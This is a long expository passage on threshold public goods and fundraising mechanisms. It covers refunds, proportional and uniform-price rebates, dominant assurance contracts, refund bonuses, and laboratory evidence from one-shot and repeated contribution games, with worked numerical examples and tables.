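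A refund can leave contributors worse off when their tokens earn a linear return even if the group misses the threshold. In a pure threshold game, contributions earn nothing below the threshold, so a refund doesn't take away any return. Suppose instead that four people have 20 tokens each, every contributed token returns 0.5 to each of them, and the threshold for a bonus is 50. If each gives 10, they fall 10 short. Each finishes with 30 if the tokens stay in the group account, but with 20 if the tokens are refunded and no longer earn anything. The refund would still protect someone who gave alone, since a person who put in all 20 tokens would finish with 20 instead of 10.

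The same numbers illustrate why optional refunds might do badly. A person who takes back 10 tokens gives up a return of 5, for a net gain of 5, while each of the other three loses 5. If three people withdraw and the fourth doesn't, the three finish with 25 each and the fourth with 15. Public-spirited contributors therefore have a new reason to worry, because they could leave their money in while everyone else withdraws.

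A weak effect in this game is therefore not good evidence that refunds are unimportant in pure threshold games, where contributors lose everything they gave if the group misses the target. Jacobson and Spraggon's groups also had few failures for a refund to prevent. In the game with 30 tokens each, by contrast, Cartwright and Stepanova's groups missed the target in 84% of rounds when they had no refund.

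## Rebates of excess money and bonuses for failed appeals

A refund protects contributors when their group misses the threshold, but they can still lose money when the group raises more than it needs. A player who expects an excess has a reason to give less, and if several players expect one, the group may fall short.

### What an extra token costs

When an organizer returns the excess in proportion to what people gave, someone who gave c out of a total of C gets back:

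Rebate = (c / C) × (C − T)

In the worked game, the threshold is 50 and contributions total 60, so everyone gets back a sixth of what they gave. A player who gave 5 tokens gets back 0.83 and pays 4.17, and one who gave 10 gets back 1.67 and pays 8.33.

Giving too much is still costly under this rule, because everyone who contributed shares the rebate. If the player who gave 5 tokens gives a sixth, the total rises to 61 and that player pays 4.92 tokens instead of 4.17. The additional 0.75 tokens go to the other contributors.

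Marks and Croson call this loss the marginal penalty: what a contributor loses by giving one more token after the group has reached the threshold. Without a rebate, the penalty is the whole token. If the organizer spends the excess on more of the good, the penalty depends on how useful the extra spending is. At the rate we assumed for the worked game, each extra token adds 0.15 to everyone's reward. The contributor loses 0.85, slightly more than under the proportional rebate, but the group gains 0.5 overall.

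In Marks and Croson's experiment, people gave most when excess money bought more of the good. Li, Anderson and Swallow (2012), in *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision*, report that contributions averaged close to the threshold with either a proportional rebate or no rebate, and did not differ significantly between the two. Groups hit the threshold exactly in 34% of rounds without a rebate but in only 7% with the proportional rebate, perhaps because the rebate made a small overshoot cost less.

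Marks and Croson advise policymakers to spend the excess on the good whenever they can, because contributions are higher and groups succeed just as often. Their example is a 1995 appeal to New York electricity customers for a green energy project, where spare money could pay for planting trees. The advice makes sense for an organizer who can use the extra money, but is less helpful to one whose main worry is missing the target.

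Proportional rebates may raise contributions more when people don't know what the good is worth to others. According to Li and colleagues, Gailmard and Palfrey found significantly higher contributions with the rebate than without it in a 2005 experiment with private values.

### Charging no more than a common price

Li and colleagues tested two other ways to return the excess. Under a uniform price cap, the organizer sets the lowest cap that raises exactly the threshold. Anyone who offered more than the cap pays only the cap, and everyone else pays their full offer. Under a uniform price auction, all payers pay the same price, and people who offered less pay nothing.

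Suppose that in the worked game five players offer 8 tokens each and five offer 4, for a total of 60:

| Rule | Each player who offered 8 pays | Each player who offered 4 pays |
|---|---|---|
| No rebate | 8 | 4 |
| Proportional rebate | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Uniform price cap | 6 | 4 |
| Uniform price auction | 0 (the good fails) | 0 (the good fails) |

The cap gives the whole rebate to the people who offered most. Someone who has already offered more than 6 tokens can offer another at no extra cost if the group would have succeeded without it.

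The auction fails even though the offers add up to more than the threshold. If all ten players paid, the price would be 5, but only five of them offered that much. If only those five paid, the price would have to be 10, and nobody offered 10. No number of payers in between works either.

Li and colleagues compared the rules in groups of about nine players, who got a refund if the group fell short. Players knew what the good was worth to them but not to the others, and didn't know the exact threshold. With the threshold at 60% of the good's expected value to the group, groups succeeded in 61% of cases with the cap, 48% with the proportional rebate and 43% with no rebate. At thresholds of 30% and 90%, the researchers found no significant difference between these rules.

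The improvement came mainly from people who valued the good highly. At the 60% threshold, people with the three highest values offered more under the cap (62% of what the good was worth to them) than under the proportional rebate (55%). Low offers hardly rose, as expected, because the cap gives no rebate to people who offer little. The comparison with no rebate is less reliable, because every session began with the no-rebate game and people had more experience when they played the others.

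The auction drew by far the largest offers, averaging 88% of the good's value at the 60% threshold, but it had the lowest provision rate at every threshold where the researchers tested it. Li and colleagues recommend the auction for finding out how much people value a good, and they recommend the cap for funding one.

### Paying people when an appeal fails

Rebates apply only when a group succeeds. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (1998) proposed changing what happens when it fails. Under a dominant assurance contract, an organizer asks people to pledge a fixed price, P. If enough people pledge, they pay and the organizer provides a good worth V to each person in the group. If too few pledge, nobody pays and each person who pledged receives a bonus, F.

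Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) has an example in which the good is worth $100 to each person and the price is $80. With a bonus of $5, one person's choice looks like this:

| How many others pledge | Pledge | Don't pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Too few, even with this person | F = $5 | $0 |
| Exactly one short | V − P = $20 | $0 |
| Enough without this person | V − P = $20 | V = $100 |

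If the contract requires a pledge from every member of the group, the case in the bottom row can't occur. Pledging then earns $5 or $20 and refusing earns nothing, so pledging is a dominant strategy. Everyone therefore pledges, the appeal succeeds and the organizer pays no bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run without paying out because depositors know they are covered.

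The bonus gives a person who expects the appeal to fail a reason to pledge. With an ordinary refund, that person would expect to gain nothing instead of $5, and would be better off not pledging if it took even a little effort. If everyone expected failure, the appeal could then fail for lack of pledges.

Requiring everyone to pledge is risky in practice, since one stubborn or absent-minded person can stop the project. Suppose the contract needs only eight people out of ten. It is still not an equilibrium for nobody to pledge, because a lone pledger would collect $5. In every equilibrium where nobody randomizes, exactly eight people pledge, so the good gets funded. But the two free-riders finish with $100 each and the eight contributors with $20 each. There are 45 ways to choose the two free-riders, and the bonus doesn't help people agree on which two.

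In the all-or-nothing game with five players, three of whom must give, the mixed equilibrium with a refund and no bonus has each player giving with a probability of 0.69, and the group succeeds 83% of the time. Adding a bonus of 3 tokens, as large as the contribution itself, raises these figures only to 0.71 and 85%, so the group still fails 15% of the time. In this game, the bonus is useful mainly for getting a pessimistic group to contribute at all.

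Tabarrok also considered the case where each person's value for the good is private. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the group is large, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to accept and fails about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. The bonus also has to be about as large as the price. So the organizer can no longer promise a token bonus and expect never to pay it.

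Tabarrok's formula implies that the organizer's expected profit in this example grows with the square root of the group's size, though he wrote that it is proportional to the size. The profit is about 2 for 100 people and about 20 for 10,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this slow growth as the main reason such contracts are unlikely to raise large sums. The problem is much smaller if the organizer can identify many people who all value the good above some known amount, and charge them that amount.

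### A bonus in proportion to the contribution

When people can give any amount, the organizer can pay each person a bonus equal to a fraction r of what they offered. According to Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, the group always funds the good in equilibrium if the total bonuses are no greater than the good's value minus its cost.

In the worked game, the good is worth 75 tokens to the group and costs 50, so the bonuses can total up to 25, a rate of 50%. A group well short of the threshold can't be in equilibrium, because any member could earn a larger bonus by offering more. At a total of exactly 50, a player who offers slightly less causes a failure and collects r × c instead of R − c. For nobody to prefer that, each contribution must satisfy:

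c ≤ R / (1 + r)

A bonus rate of 20% lowers the most anyone will pay from 7.5 tokens to 6.25, so at most two players can free-ride instead of three. At 50%, nobody will pay more than 5 tokens, and the only threshold equilibrium left is an equal split. So a proportional bonus can help people agree on who pays, unlike the fixed bonus in the five-player game.

The first laboratory results were less clear than the theory. People in Cason and Zubrickas's experiment responded to bonuses in the predicted direction, but with systematic errors. Tabarrok's essay in Cato Unbound reports that bonuses increased provision. In *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets*, Li, Liu and Swallow (2021) found no strong evidence from the same experiment that bonuses generally work better than a plain refund.

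### Two-minute crowdfunding campaigns

In that experiment, everyone decided once, at the same time. Cason and Zubrickas followed it in 2019 with a laboratory version of crowdfunding, in which people could pledge repeatedly while watching the total rise. Li, Liu and Swallow report that the bonuses helped most when two independent projects were open at once.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, reused eight groups from that experiment and added new ones. Ten people had two minutes to raise 300 laboratory dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them and about 600 to the group on average. They could see every pledge but couldn't withdraw their own. If the campaign failed, they got a refund. Some projects offered a 20% refund bonus on all pledges, and others offered it only on pledges made in the first minute.

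| Bonus | Campaigns that succeeded | Average shortfall when they failed | Average bonuses paid per campaign | Average net gain per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 | 0 | 140 |
| 20% at any time | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 | 21 | 158 |
| 20% in the first minute | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 | 13 | 190 |

The net gain is the project's value minus contributions when a campaign succeeded, and a loss equal to the bonuses paid when it failed. Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The success rate was higher with the early bonus than with the other, but that difference could be due to chance.

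The bonuses seem to have worked by preventing the collapse that can, in theory, happen with a plain refund. In failed campaigns, 22% of people pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8% with either bonus. Campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered without a bonus, but often did with the any-time bonus.

Smaller bonuses were less effective. With a 10% early bonus, 49% of campaigns succeeded, and with a fixed bonus of 3 for anyone who pledged at least 30, 50% did. Doubling the fixed bonus to 6 raised the rate to 63%. Only four groups tried each of these versions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

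Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a related experiment by the same three researchers on land deals that need several owners to sell. An owner who holds out while enough others agree can earn more, much like a free-rider. With a bonus for owners who had agreed to a sale that fell through, the number of agreements in the second half of the sessions was 35% higher, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

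### Fixed payments as a target

Li, Liu and Swallow used a fixed bonus that they call an assurance payment. To qualify for a payment of 14, a person had to offer at least 14. If the group fell short, that person got the offer back plus 14. Groups of five to seven people could fund up to six units of a good. Each unit cost 10 per person and was worth less than the one before.

| Unit | Expected step return | Provision rate, no payment | Provision rate, payment of 14 on the first three units |
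|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 80% | 95% |
| Second | 1.8 | 53% | 77% |
| Third | 1.6 | 13% | 45% |

A payment of 18 on the first unit raised its provision rate to 90%. Payments of 10 made no significant difference to the first two units but helped with the third. Li, Liu and Swallow argue that the payment gives people a number to aim for. Among people who valued a unit at 14 or more, 39% offered exactly 14 when the payment was 14, compared with fewer than 1% when there was no payment. If the payment is too low, people who would gain from offering more may offer only that amount.

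These payments were much larger than the 20% bonus in the crowdfunding experiment, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which design is better. *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision* (2022) also found that fixed payments outperformed a plain refund when the group could fund only one unit.

### Who pays the bonuses

In Tabarrok's simplest model, the appeal always succeeds, so nobody has to pay the bonus. But in the laboratory, a third of campaigns failed even with the most successful bonus, so somebody has to fund it.

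An organizer could do so by setting the target above what the project costs. Cason and colleagues calculated what the organizer would have earned if the target of 300 were 10% or 20% above cost, and if the organizer kept any excess contributions. Their figures also imply what would happen with no markup:

| Markup over cost | No bonus | 20% at any time | 20% in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
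| None | 4 | −13 | −2 |
| 10% | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| 20% | 25 | 17 | 32 |

At a 10% markup, the organizer does about as well with the early bonus as with no bonus, since the difference of 1 is well within the margin of error. The early bonus looks clearly better only at 20%. The any-time bonus helps the group but is worse for the organizer at every markup in the table. Tabarrok expects competition between organizers to push the price down to cost, but if some appeals fail, the price also has to cover the bonuses.

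Li, Liu and Swallow suggest that a patron could fund the assurance payments, much as donors now offer matching funds. In their experiment, the organizer always earned less with assurance payments than without them. The organizer still made a profit with payments of 14 on the first three units, and this version produced the highest total gain to everyone. With payments of 10 on all six units, the organizer lost money because contributors' gains exceeded the value of the units minus their cost.

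A larger bonus can cost less overall. Li, Liu and Swallow found that when a unit failed, about 67% of people were owed the bonus if it was 10, but only 38% if it was 14, because fewer had offered enough to qualify. The average payout per person was therefore about 6.7 with the smaller bonus and 5.3 with the larger one.

### Pledging in the hope of failure

A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, worries that people who don't care about a project will pledge just to get the bonus, and will be upset or even try to sabotage the project if it looks likely to succeed.

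In the $80 example, someone who places no value on the good gains $5 if the appeal fails and loses $80 if it succeeds. That person can expect to profit from pledging only if the chance of success is below about 6%, or below about 17% with a 20% proportional bonus. More than 60% of the campaigns with bonuses succeeded, so someone who pledged in the hope of failure, without knowing which would fail, would have lost money on average. If many people did this, their pledges would also make success more likely.

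The risk is greater when people can watch the total. Someone who sees a campaign 100 short with two seconds left can pledge 50 and be fairly confident of collecting a bonus of 10. With the any-time bonus, Cason and colleagues saw a rush of pledges at the end. Half of the campaigns that got close enough for a single contributor to complete them reached that point only in the last ten seconds or so, which left little time for anyone to close the gap. Some late pledgers may have been hoping for a bonus, while others may have been waiting to see whether their money was needed.

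Restricting the bonus to the first minute removes the reward for pledging late to a campaign that is going to fail. People who pledged early could still profit from failure if they then stopped contributing, but many kept contributing. Halfway through, these campaigns had raised an average of 234 of the 300 they needed, compared with 165 when the bonus was available at any time.

### Projects that cost more than they are worth

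An organizer who overestimates a project's value may have to pay bonuses when people reject it. Suppose the $80 contract needs all ten people, but the project is worth only $60 to each of them and costs $700. In Tabarrok's model, nine people pledge and the tenth refuses. The project rightly fails, and the organizer pays $45 in bonuses.

But this outcome requires people to know which of them should refuse. If they all randomize in the same way, each pledges with a probability of about 84%, at which the chance of a $5 bonus balances the risk of overpaying by $20. About one time in six, all ten pledge and the group pays $800 for something worth $600. A refund without a bonus would give them no reason to take that risk.

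The crowdfunding experiment can't show how often this would happen, because every project in it was worth at least 469 and needed only 300. In Li, Liu and Swallow's study, the sixth unit was worth less than it cost in about half of cases, and no group ever funded it. This is only mildly reassuring, because groups had to fund the first five units before they could reach the sixth, and they very rarely did.

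Bonuses might also help people avoid bad projects. An organizer with a strong project is less likely to have to pay them, so offering them is less risky. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2024) argues that investors can therefore treat the offer of a bonus as a sign of quality, and reports an experiment that supports this. The signal depends on organizers knowing roughly what their projects are worth to other people, because an overconfident organizer would also offer the bonus.

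## What people do when they play once

Most of the provision rates cited so far come from groups that played many rounds. People who decide only once, like the Oregon faculty, can't influence later totals or punish free-riders, and with no earlier totals to learn from, they can only guess what the others will do.

Players in the first round of a repeated game have no experience yet, like people who play once, but they know that more rounds are coming. Suppose a player in the worked game, without a refund, is sure that the first of 25 rounds will fail. In a single game, that player should keep all their tokens. In the repeated game, giving 5 tokens might persuade others to give, and 24 successful rounds would earn the player 60 tokens more than 24 rounds in which nobody gives. Raising the chance of those 24 successes by just over 8 percentage points would make up for the 5 tokens. Another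 player might start low, knowing there will be time to give more later. So first-round contributions could be higher or lower than what the same people would give if they played once.

Contributions also vary a lot with who is playing. *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods* (Rondeau, Schulze and Poe, 1999) compares first-round contributions in earlier experiments as a share of what the good was worth to the players. In two experiments by Cadsby and Maynes, the share ranged from 40% in all-male groups to 85% in groups of nurses.

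### The same decision with and without a threshold

In *Economists free ride, does anyone else?* (1981), Marwell and Ames summarize experiments they ran by phone and mail, mostly with high school students in Madison, Wisconsin. A typical student had 225 tokens, worth one cent each if kept. Marwell and Ames told the students they were in groups of 80, although no group of that size existed.

In one version, the group account paid very little unless the group gave at least 8,000 of its 18,000 tokens, a threshold share of 44%. In the other, earnings rose in equal steps. Here is what each student could earn from the group account when all had an equal interest in it:

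| Tokens given by the group | With the threshold | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 to 7,999 | $0.68 | $1.65 |
| 8,000 to 9,999 | $4.00 | $2.20 |
| 10,000 to 11,999 | $4.38 | $2.75 |
| 18,000 | $5.63 | $4.95 |

Students gave an average of 112.8 tokens with the threshold and 113 without it, about half of what they had.

The threshold may have made so little difference because one student in a group of 80 rarely determines whether the group reaches it. An equal share of the 8,000-token threshold was 100 tokens, or $1. If the other 79 students gave the average amount, and their contributions varied about as much as in the basic experiment, there was only about a 2% chance that those 100 tokens would take the group past the threshold. Reaching it was worth an extra $3.32 to each student, so the expected return on the dollar was about 7 cents, compared with about 3 cents without the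 threshold. A selfish student should have kept nearly everything in both versions.

The students must have had other reasons to give, and fairness was probably one of them. In most of the experiments, more than three quarters of participants thought a fair contribution was at least about half of a person's tokens. The people who gave most both thought fairness required a large contribution and said they were concerned about being fair.

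In the version without the threshold, earnings rose only at every 2,000 tokens. It therefore had nine small thresholds of its own, so the comparison isn't quite between a threshold game and a linear one. Despite the result, the height of a threshold can still matter. At an average of 112.8 tokens, 80 students would give 9,024, which is enough for a threshold of 8,000 but not for one of 10,000.

Marwell and Ames also told some students that they were in groups of four with a threshold. Students who would profit even if they paid for the good alone gave 87% of their tokens, and the others gave about 60%. The 60% is somewhat more than the 51% given in the supposed groups of 80, as we would expect if people in small groups see that their own contribution is more likely to matter.

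### Choosing who will contribute

People who play once can coordinate much better if they can talk first. van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, gave small groups an all-or-nothing game that required a certain number of contributors. The groups that could talk worked out exactly how many people had to give and chose who would. All of them got the good, with almost no wasted contributions. Groups that couldn't talk failed 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of their successes had too many contributors, so fewer than a third of these groups had exactly the right number.

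Dawes and colleagues' seven-person game, with $5 to give or keep, a reward of $10 and no refund, helps show why this works. Suppose the group needs three contributors and names them, and the other four keep their money. One of the three then faces this choice:

| What the other two named people do | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | $10 | $5 |
| Only one gives, or neither does | $0 | $5 |

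If the other two give, the third person is pivotal and loses $5 by backing out. Giving is worthwhile if there is a better than even chance that both of the others will give, which requires each of them to be at least 71% likely to give. The four people who weren't named have no reason to contribute.

Without the agreement, if the other six players are all equally likely to give, a player's chance of being pivotal is at most 33%. Naming the contributors can raise it almost to 100%. van de Kragt and colleagues call this property "criticalness". They point out that giving still isn't a dominant strategy, since a named contributor depends on the other named people being reasonable too, though all of them are in the same position and know it.

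An agreement like this would be much weaker in a linear game, because someone who promised to give 10 tokens would still earn more by keeping them, even if everybody else contributed as promised. With a threshold and exactly enough named contributors, a person who breaks the promise earns less than by honoring it.

The agreement becomes more fragile as the number of contributors grows. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but a group needs 60 people to give and names exactly 60. If each is 99% reliable, there is a 55% chance that the other 59 will all give, which is just enough to make giving worthwhile for a named person. If each is 98% reliable, the chance falls to 30%. The group could name a few extra people in case someone drops out, but then no one would be pivotal if everybody kept their word. Van de Kragt and colleagues acknowledge that unreasonable members are a bigger problem in larger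 groups, but argue that groups can adapt in ways that make the problem less serious.

### Meeting without talking

*Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* tested whether a brief meeting helps when people can't make an agreement. The 94 pairs trained with the equipment and then played the threshold game once. Before playing, half of the pairs met as avatars and sorted shells and fish together without speaking, while the others sorted them alone.

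In the main game, each participant had five minutes to dispose of 56 items. Recycling an item correctly earned 10 cents, and throwing it in the general waste earned 20 cents. If the pair reached its threshold of 84 correctly recycled items, each participant received €10. Recycling an equal share of 42 items therefore cost each participant €4.20 in lost earnings.

Of the 47 pairs that had met, 28 (60%) reached the threshold, compared with 20 of the 47 (43%) that hadn't. This difference could be due to chance. Pairs that had met also earned about €4.10 more per pair, which the paper attributes to better coordination and less wasted recycling. But each success paid a pair €20, so the difference in success rates accounts for about €3.40 of that, and the evidence that meeting helped people avoid waste is weak.

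The failures also had little to do with free-riding. A person who recycled only an equal share would have put 14 items in the general waste, but people put in fewer than two on average. They left about 15% of the items unsorted and put another 8% in the wrong recycling bin. Most seem to have been trying to recycle as much as they could, and many pairs failed because they ran out of time or made mistakes.

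### Groups of 6 and 50

Rondeau and colleagues wanted to know whether a large group of strangers would pay for a good in a single appeal. Players could give any amount, with a refund and a proportional rebate. They knew how much they valued the good, but not how much the others did or what the threshold was. It was about 25% of the group's endowment.

The experiment compared three groups of 6 with one group of 50. Everyone had 5 experimental dollars, and the good was worth between 2.12 and 3.90 to each person.

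| | Groups of 6 | Group of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 18 volunteers | An entire class |
| Value of each endowment in US money | $1.25 | $5 |
| Decision studied | First of several rounds | Only round |
| Threshold as a share of the good's total value | 38% | 39% |
| Contributions as a share of the good's total value | 66.7% | 107.1% |
| Contributions as a multiple of the threshold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

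The group of 50 offered a much larger share of the good's value than the small groups did, but its size may not be the reason. The students came from different classes, and the stakes were four times as high in the large group. People who volunteer for an experiment may also differ from a whole class. Rondeau and colleagues argue that the comparison is conservative because repetition should have raised contributions in the small groups, where players could use early contributions to encourage one another. That would be true if people start generously, but some may have started low to see what the others would do.

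About a quarter of the people in the large group seem to have wanted to give more than their endowment allowed, so the true gap may have been larger. But with only one large group and three small ones, we can't separate the effect of size from the other differences. In a game with a known threshold and no refund, Marwell and Ames's students gave a slightly larger share of their tokens in groups of four than in groups of 80. Together, the two experiments don't establish that people give more in larger groups.

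A larger group's total is more predictable because unusually high and low contributions tend to cancel out. If individual contributions vary as much as they did in the group of 50, the total typically differs from its expected value by about 5% for 50 people, compared with about 16% for 6. This predictability helps a group whose expected total is a little above the threshold but hurts one whose expected total is a little below, because that group needs an unusually high total to succeed.

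### Reaching the threshold and revealing what the good is worth

On average, the groups of 6 gave far more than they needed, even though they offered only two thirds of what the good was worth to them. That would suit a fundraiser, but it would be less useful to an official trying to find out whether a project is worth its cost.

Economists say that a funding rule reveals demand if people offer what the good is worth to them. If the group's offers matched the good's total value, projects worth more than their cost would succeed and those worth less would fail. Offers at 67% of value would miss the threshold for a project worth 1.2 times its cost. Offers at 107% would fund that project, but they would also fund one worth slightly less than it costs.

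Revealing demand is also different from playing a threshold equilibrium. The group of 50 offered almost three times the threshold, so most members could have offered less without putting the good at risk if they had known what the others were offering.

A possible explanation is that the players had no threshold to aim for. Rondeau and colleagues tested this with three groups of 45 students from a natural resources course. Each student had $6, and the good was worth an average of $3 to them. The threshold was $45, so an equal share was only $1. The groups played once and differed only in what they knew:

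| What the players knew | Average offer | Offers as a share of the good's total value | Players who offered exactly $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size and threshold | $2.89 | 96.3% | 7 |
| Group size only | $2.86 | 95.2% | 3 |
| Threshold only | $3.38 | 112.6% | 4 |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Even the students who could work out an equal share mostly ignored it, and together they offered $130 for a good that cost $45.

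These results show that the large group's offers were not peculiar to one class. However, individual offers varied so much that the averages are imprecise. For the group that knew both numbers, the data are consistent with average offers anywhere from about 74% to 118% of the good's value. No group of 6 played once for the same stakes, so we cannot isolate the effect of group size.

Offers matched value only for the group as a whole. Some people offered much less than the good was worth to them, and others offered more. People who offer too much can lose money if the group only just reaches the threshold, but here the rebate prevented that. In the group of 50, people got back about 64% of what they offered, so even someone who offered all $5 paid only about $1.80, less than the good was worth to anyone. Those who offered too much couldn't have known this in advance. Rondeau and colleagues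 suggest that some may have wanted to help other people, and some may have wrongly thought that the refund and rebate protected them from any loss.

### A threshold compared with an open-ended appeal

Many fundraisers set no threshold and spend whatever they receive. In *VCM or PPM?*, Rondeau, Poe and Schulze (2005) compared this approach with a funding threshold, using 621 students who decided without seeing any results. The good cost $100 or $250 and was worth between $1 and $14 to each student. The threshold version had a refund and a proportional rebate. In the open-ended version, each dollar bought a little of the good until the group had covered the full cost, and contributors got no refund or rebate.

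Offers rose with the good's value in both versions, but more steeply with a threshold. Their fitted estimates of the average offer are:

| What the good is worth to a student | Offer with a threshold | Offer in an open-ended appeal |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3.39 | $2.85 |
| $5 | $4.71 | $3.36 |
| $10 | $6.91 | $4.21 |
| $14 | $8.67 | $4.89 |

With a threshold, the average offer exceeds the good's value when the good is worth less than about $4.49 and falls below it when the good is worth more. In the 1999 experiments, the good was worth an average of $3 to $3.26 to each student, near the point where offers and value match. Rondeau and colleagues therefore describe the match between offers and value in those experiments as a special case. Their estimates suggest that if the good had been worth $10 to everyone, the group would have offered only 69% of its value.

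The researchers estimated how often groups would succeed by combining the students' decisions into 215,000 pairs of simulated groups, each with 24 to 66 members and a good that cost $250. This was reasonable because the students knew only that they were in a large group, but for the same reason the simulation can't show how people respond to group size.

On average, groups with a threshold offered 77% of the good's value, and groups in the open-ended appeal gave 49%. When the good was worth more than it cost, groups with a threshold funded it 69% of the time. The average gain to a group depended on the step return:

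| Step return | Average gain with a threshold | Average gain from an open-ended appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −$0.07 | −$15.74 |
| 1 to 1.4 | $20.88 | $30.72 |
| 1.4 or more | $171.99 | $89.15 |

If people offer about 77% of what a good is worth to them, they can cover its cost only when it is worth about 1.3 times as much as it costs (a step return of 1.3). In the simulation, groups with a threshold failed less often as the step return rose, from 96% of the time when it was between 1 and 1.05 to 68% when it was around 1.2 and 16% when it was just below 1.5. An open-ended appeal does better for a good that is only slightly worthwhile, because the group gets part of it instead of nothing. When the good isn't worth its cost, funding part of it wastes money.

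Across all the simulated groups, those with a threshold obtained 88% of the possible gains, compared with 48% for those in the open-ended appeal. These percentages depend on the mix of projects, which included many with high step returns. A fundraiser whose projects are barely worth funding would have less reason to set a threshold.

Rondeau and colleagues also tried both rules on 20 members of the Cornell Council, alumni who advise Cornell University. The members set a goal of $1,000 to fund an award for the best undergraduate thesis on an environmental topic. Each member committed one sum under the threshold rule and another under the open-ended rule, knowing that only one would count. In total, they offered $941 with the threshold and $751 without it. A coin toss selected the open-ended rule, so the council collected $751 for the award. Under the threshold rule, the members would have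 fallen $59 short and funded no award.

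## What happens when the game is repeated

A threshold game can run over several rounds in two ways. In most of the experiments described so far, people replay the whole game, with a new endowment and a new chance to earn the reward each round. Neighbors who collect money for a street party every summer play this kind of game, and if they raise too little one year, they miss only that year's party. In other games, people have a single endowment, contribute to a single target over several rounds, and can't try again if they miss it, like neighbors saving up to repair a shared roof.

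### Threats when everyone knows the last round

In the linear game, players who know which round is last have no selfish reason to contribute in any round. Each player does best by giving nothing in the last round, whatever happened before. Giving in the second-to-last round can't change that, so players have no selfish reason to give then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

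The argument depends on the last round having only one possible outcome for selfish players. The last round has many possible outcomes in the worked game, which has ten players with ten tokens each, a threshold of 50, a reward of 7.5 and no refund. If the players split the cost equally, each earns 12.5 tokens. If nobody gives anything, each earns 10. Players can therefore base their choices in the last round on what happened earlier.

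Suppose the group plays twice and wants a cushion in the first round in case somebody makes a mistake. Each player gives 5.2 tokens, for a total of 52. In a single round this would be unstable, because any player could save 2 tokens by giving 3.2. But suppose everyone expects an equal split in the second round if the first total was 52, and no contributions if it was lower. A player who saves 2 tokens in the first round then loses 2.5 in the second.

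The threat to stop contributing is credible in a narrow sense, since nobody gains by giving alone once everyone expects the others to give nothing. But carrying it out hurts the people who do so as much as the person who cut back, and after a small lapse they might well prefer to overlook it.

Some threats, when carried out, hurt only the offender. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara pay for a new playground every year, with the same cost of 25 and the same values of 5, 10 and 20. Cara is supposed to pay 10 each year, but if she ever pays less, she must pay 20 in every later year. Both ways of dividing the cost are equilibria. Switching to the second costs Cara 10 more a year and saves Ann and Ben 5 each, so they have reason to carry out the threat. But they need to know who gave what. Cadsby and Maynes told players only the group's total, so nobody could single out a free-rider.

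Repetition also lets players take turns free-riding. In the all-or-nothing game where three of five players have to give and the two free-riders earn 3 tokens more, a rota over five rounds can give everyone two free rides and the same total earnings. Each round is an equilibrium by itself, so players can follow the rota through the last round without threatening to punish anyone. Players who can't talk would have to discover the rota by trial and error.

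A threshold doesn't always make threats possible. If the players in the worked game had to give all ten tokens or none, a contributor would give up 10 tokens for a reward of 7.5. Nobody would contribute in the last round, even to meet the threshold, so backward induction applies as it does in the linear game.

### The same good for 14 rounds

Threats and rotas work only if the same people meet again. Some experimenters therefore reshuffle the groups after every round, so players can learn the game but can't reward or punish anyone in particular. Bagnoli and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, only reshuffled groups and the final round of a fixed group test a theory about a single decision.

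Bagnoli and McKee (1991) tested the argument that a refund is enough to get a good funded. Fixed groups played 14 rounds with a refund and, in the base case, a threshold of 25% of the group's endowment.

| Groups | Rounds that succeeded | Provision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, first nine rounds | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| Five people, last five rounds | 33 of 35 | 94% |
| Five people, all rounds | 85 of 98 | 87% |
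| Ten people, all rounds | 19 of 28 | 68% |

The groups of five did far better than the 40% to 60% typical of later experiments. They also improved with practice, although groups whose members had unequal incomes or valued the good differently took longer to settle. The result for larger groups comes from only two groups, but it is higher than the 41% that Cadsby and Maynes found in groups of ten with a refund and the same threshold share.

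Mysker, Olson and Williams (1996), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Threshold Public Good*, reported less consistent success in later experiments. Bagnoli and McKee's results show that people can learn to fund a good almost every time, but they don't establish that most groups will.

### Three goods in a row

Bagnoli and colleagues then made the task harder by letting groups of five, with 275 tokens between them, buy up to four units of a good, one after another. Each unit cost 50 tokens. The units were worth 100, 90, 80 and 50 to the group, so the members did best by buying at least three. If they missed the threshold for a unit, they got back what they had offered for it and the round ended.

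Six fixed groups played 15 rounds each and bought at least three units in 50 of their 90 rounds (56%). That looks much worse than the 87% for a single good, but the group-by-group data show where the failures came from:

| Unit | Rounds in which groups tried to fund it | Rounds in which they succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 75 (83%) |
| Second | 75 | 64 (85%) |
| Third | 64 | 50 (78%) |

Groups funded each unit nearly as often as groups in Bagnoli and McKee's experiment funded a single good. A group that succeeds 87% of the time would succeed three times in a row only about 65% of the time, so much of the decline comes from requiring three successes.

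People also gave more than necessary. In a separate series with reshuffled groups, contributions averaged 55.1 tokens for the first unit, 53.1 for the second and 51.7 for the third. Contributions may have been higher for the earlier units because more was at stake. A group that missed the first unit lost the chance to gain 120 tokens, compared with only 30 for the third.

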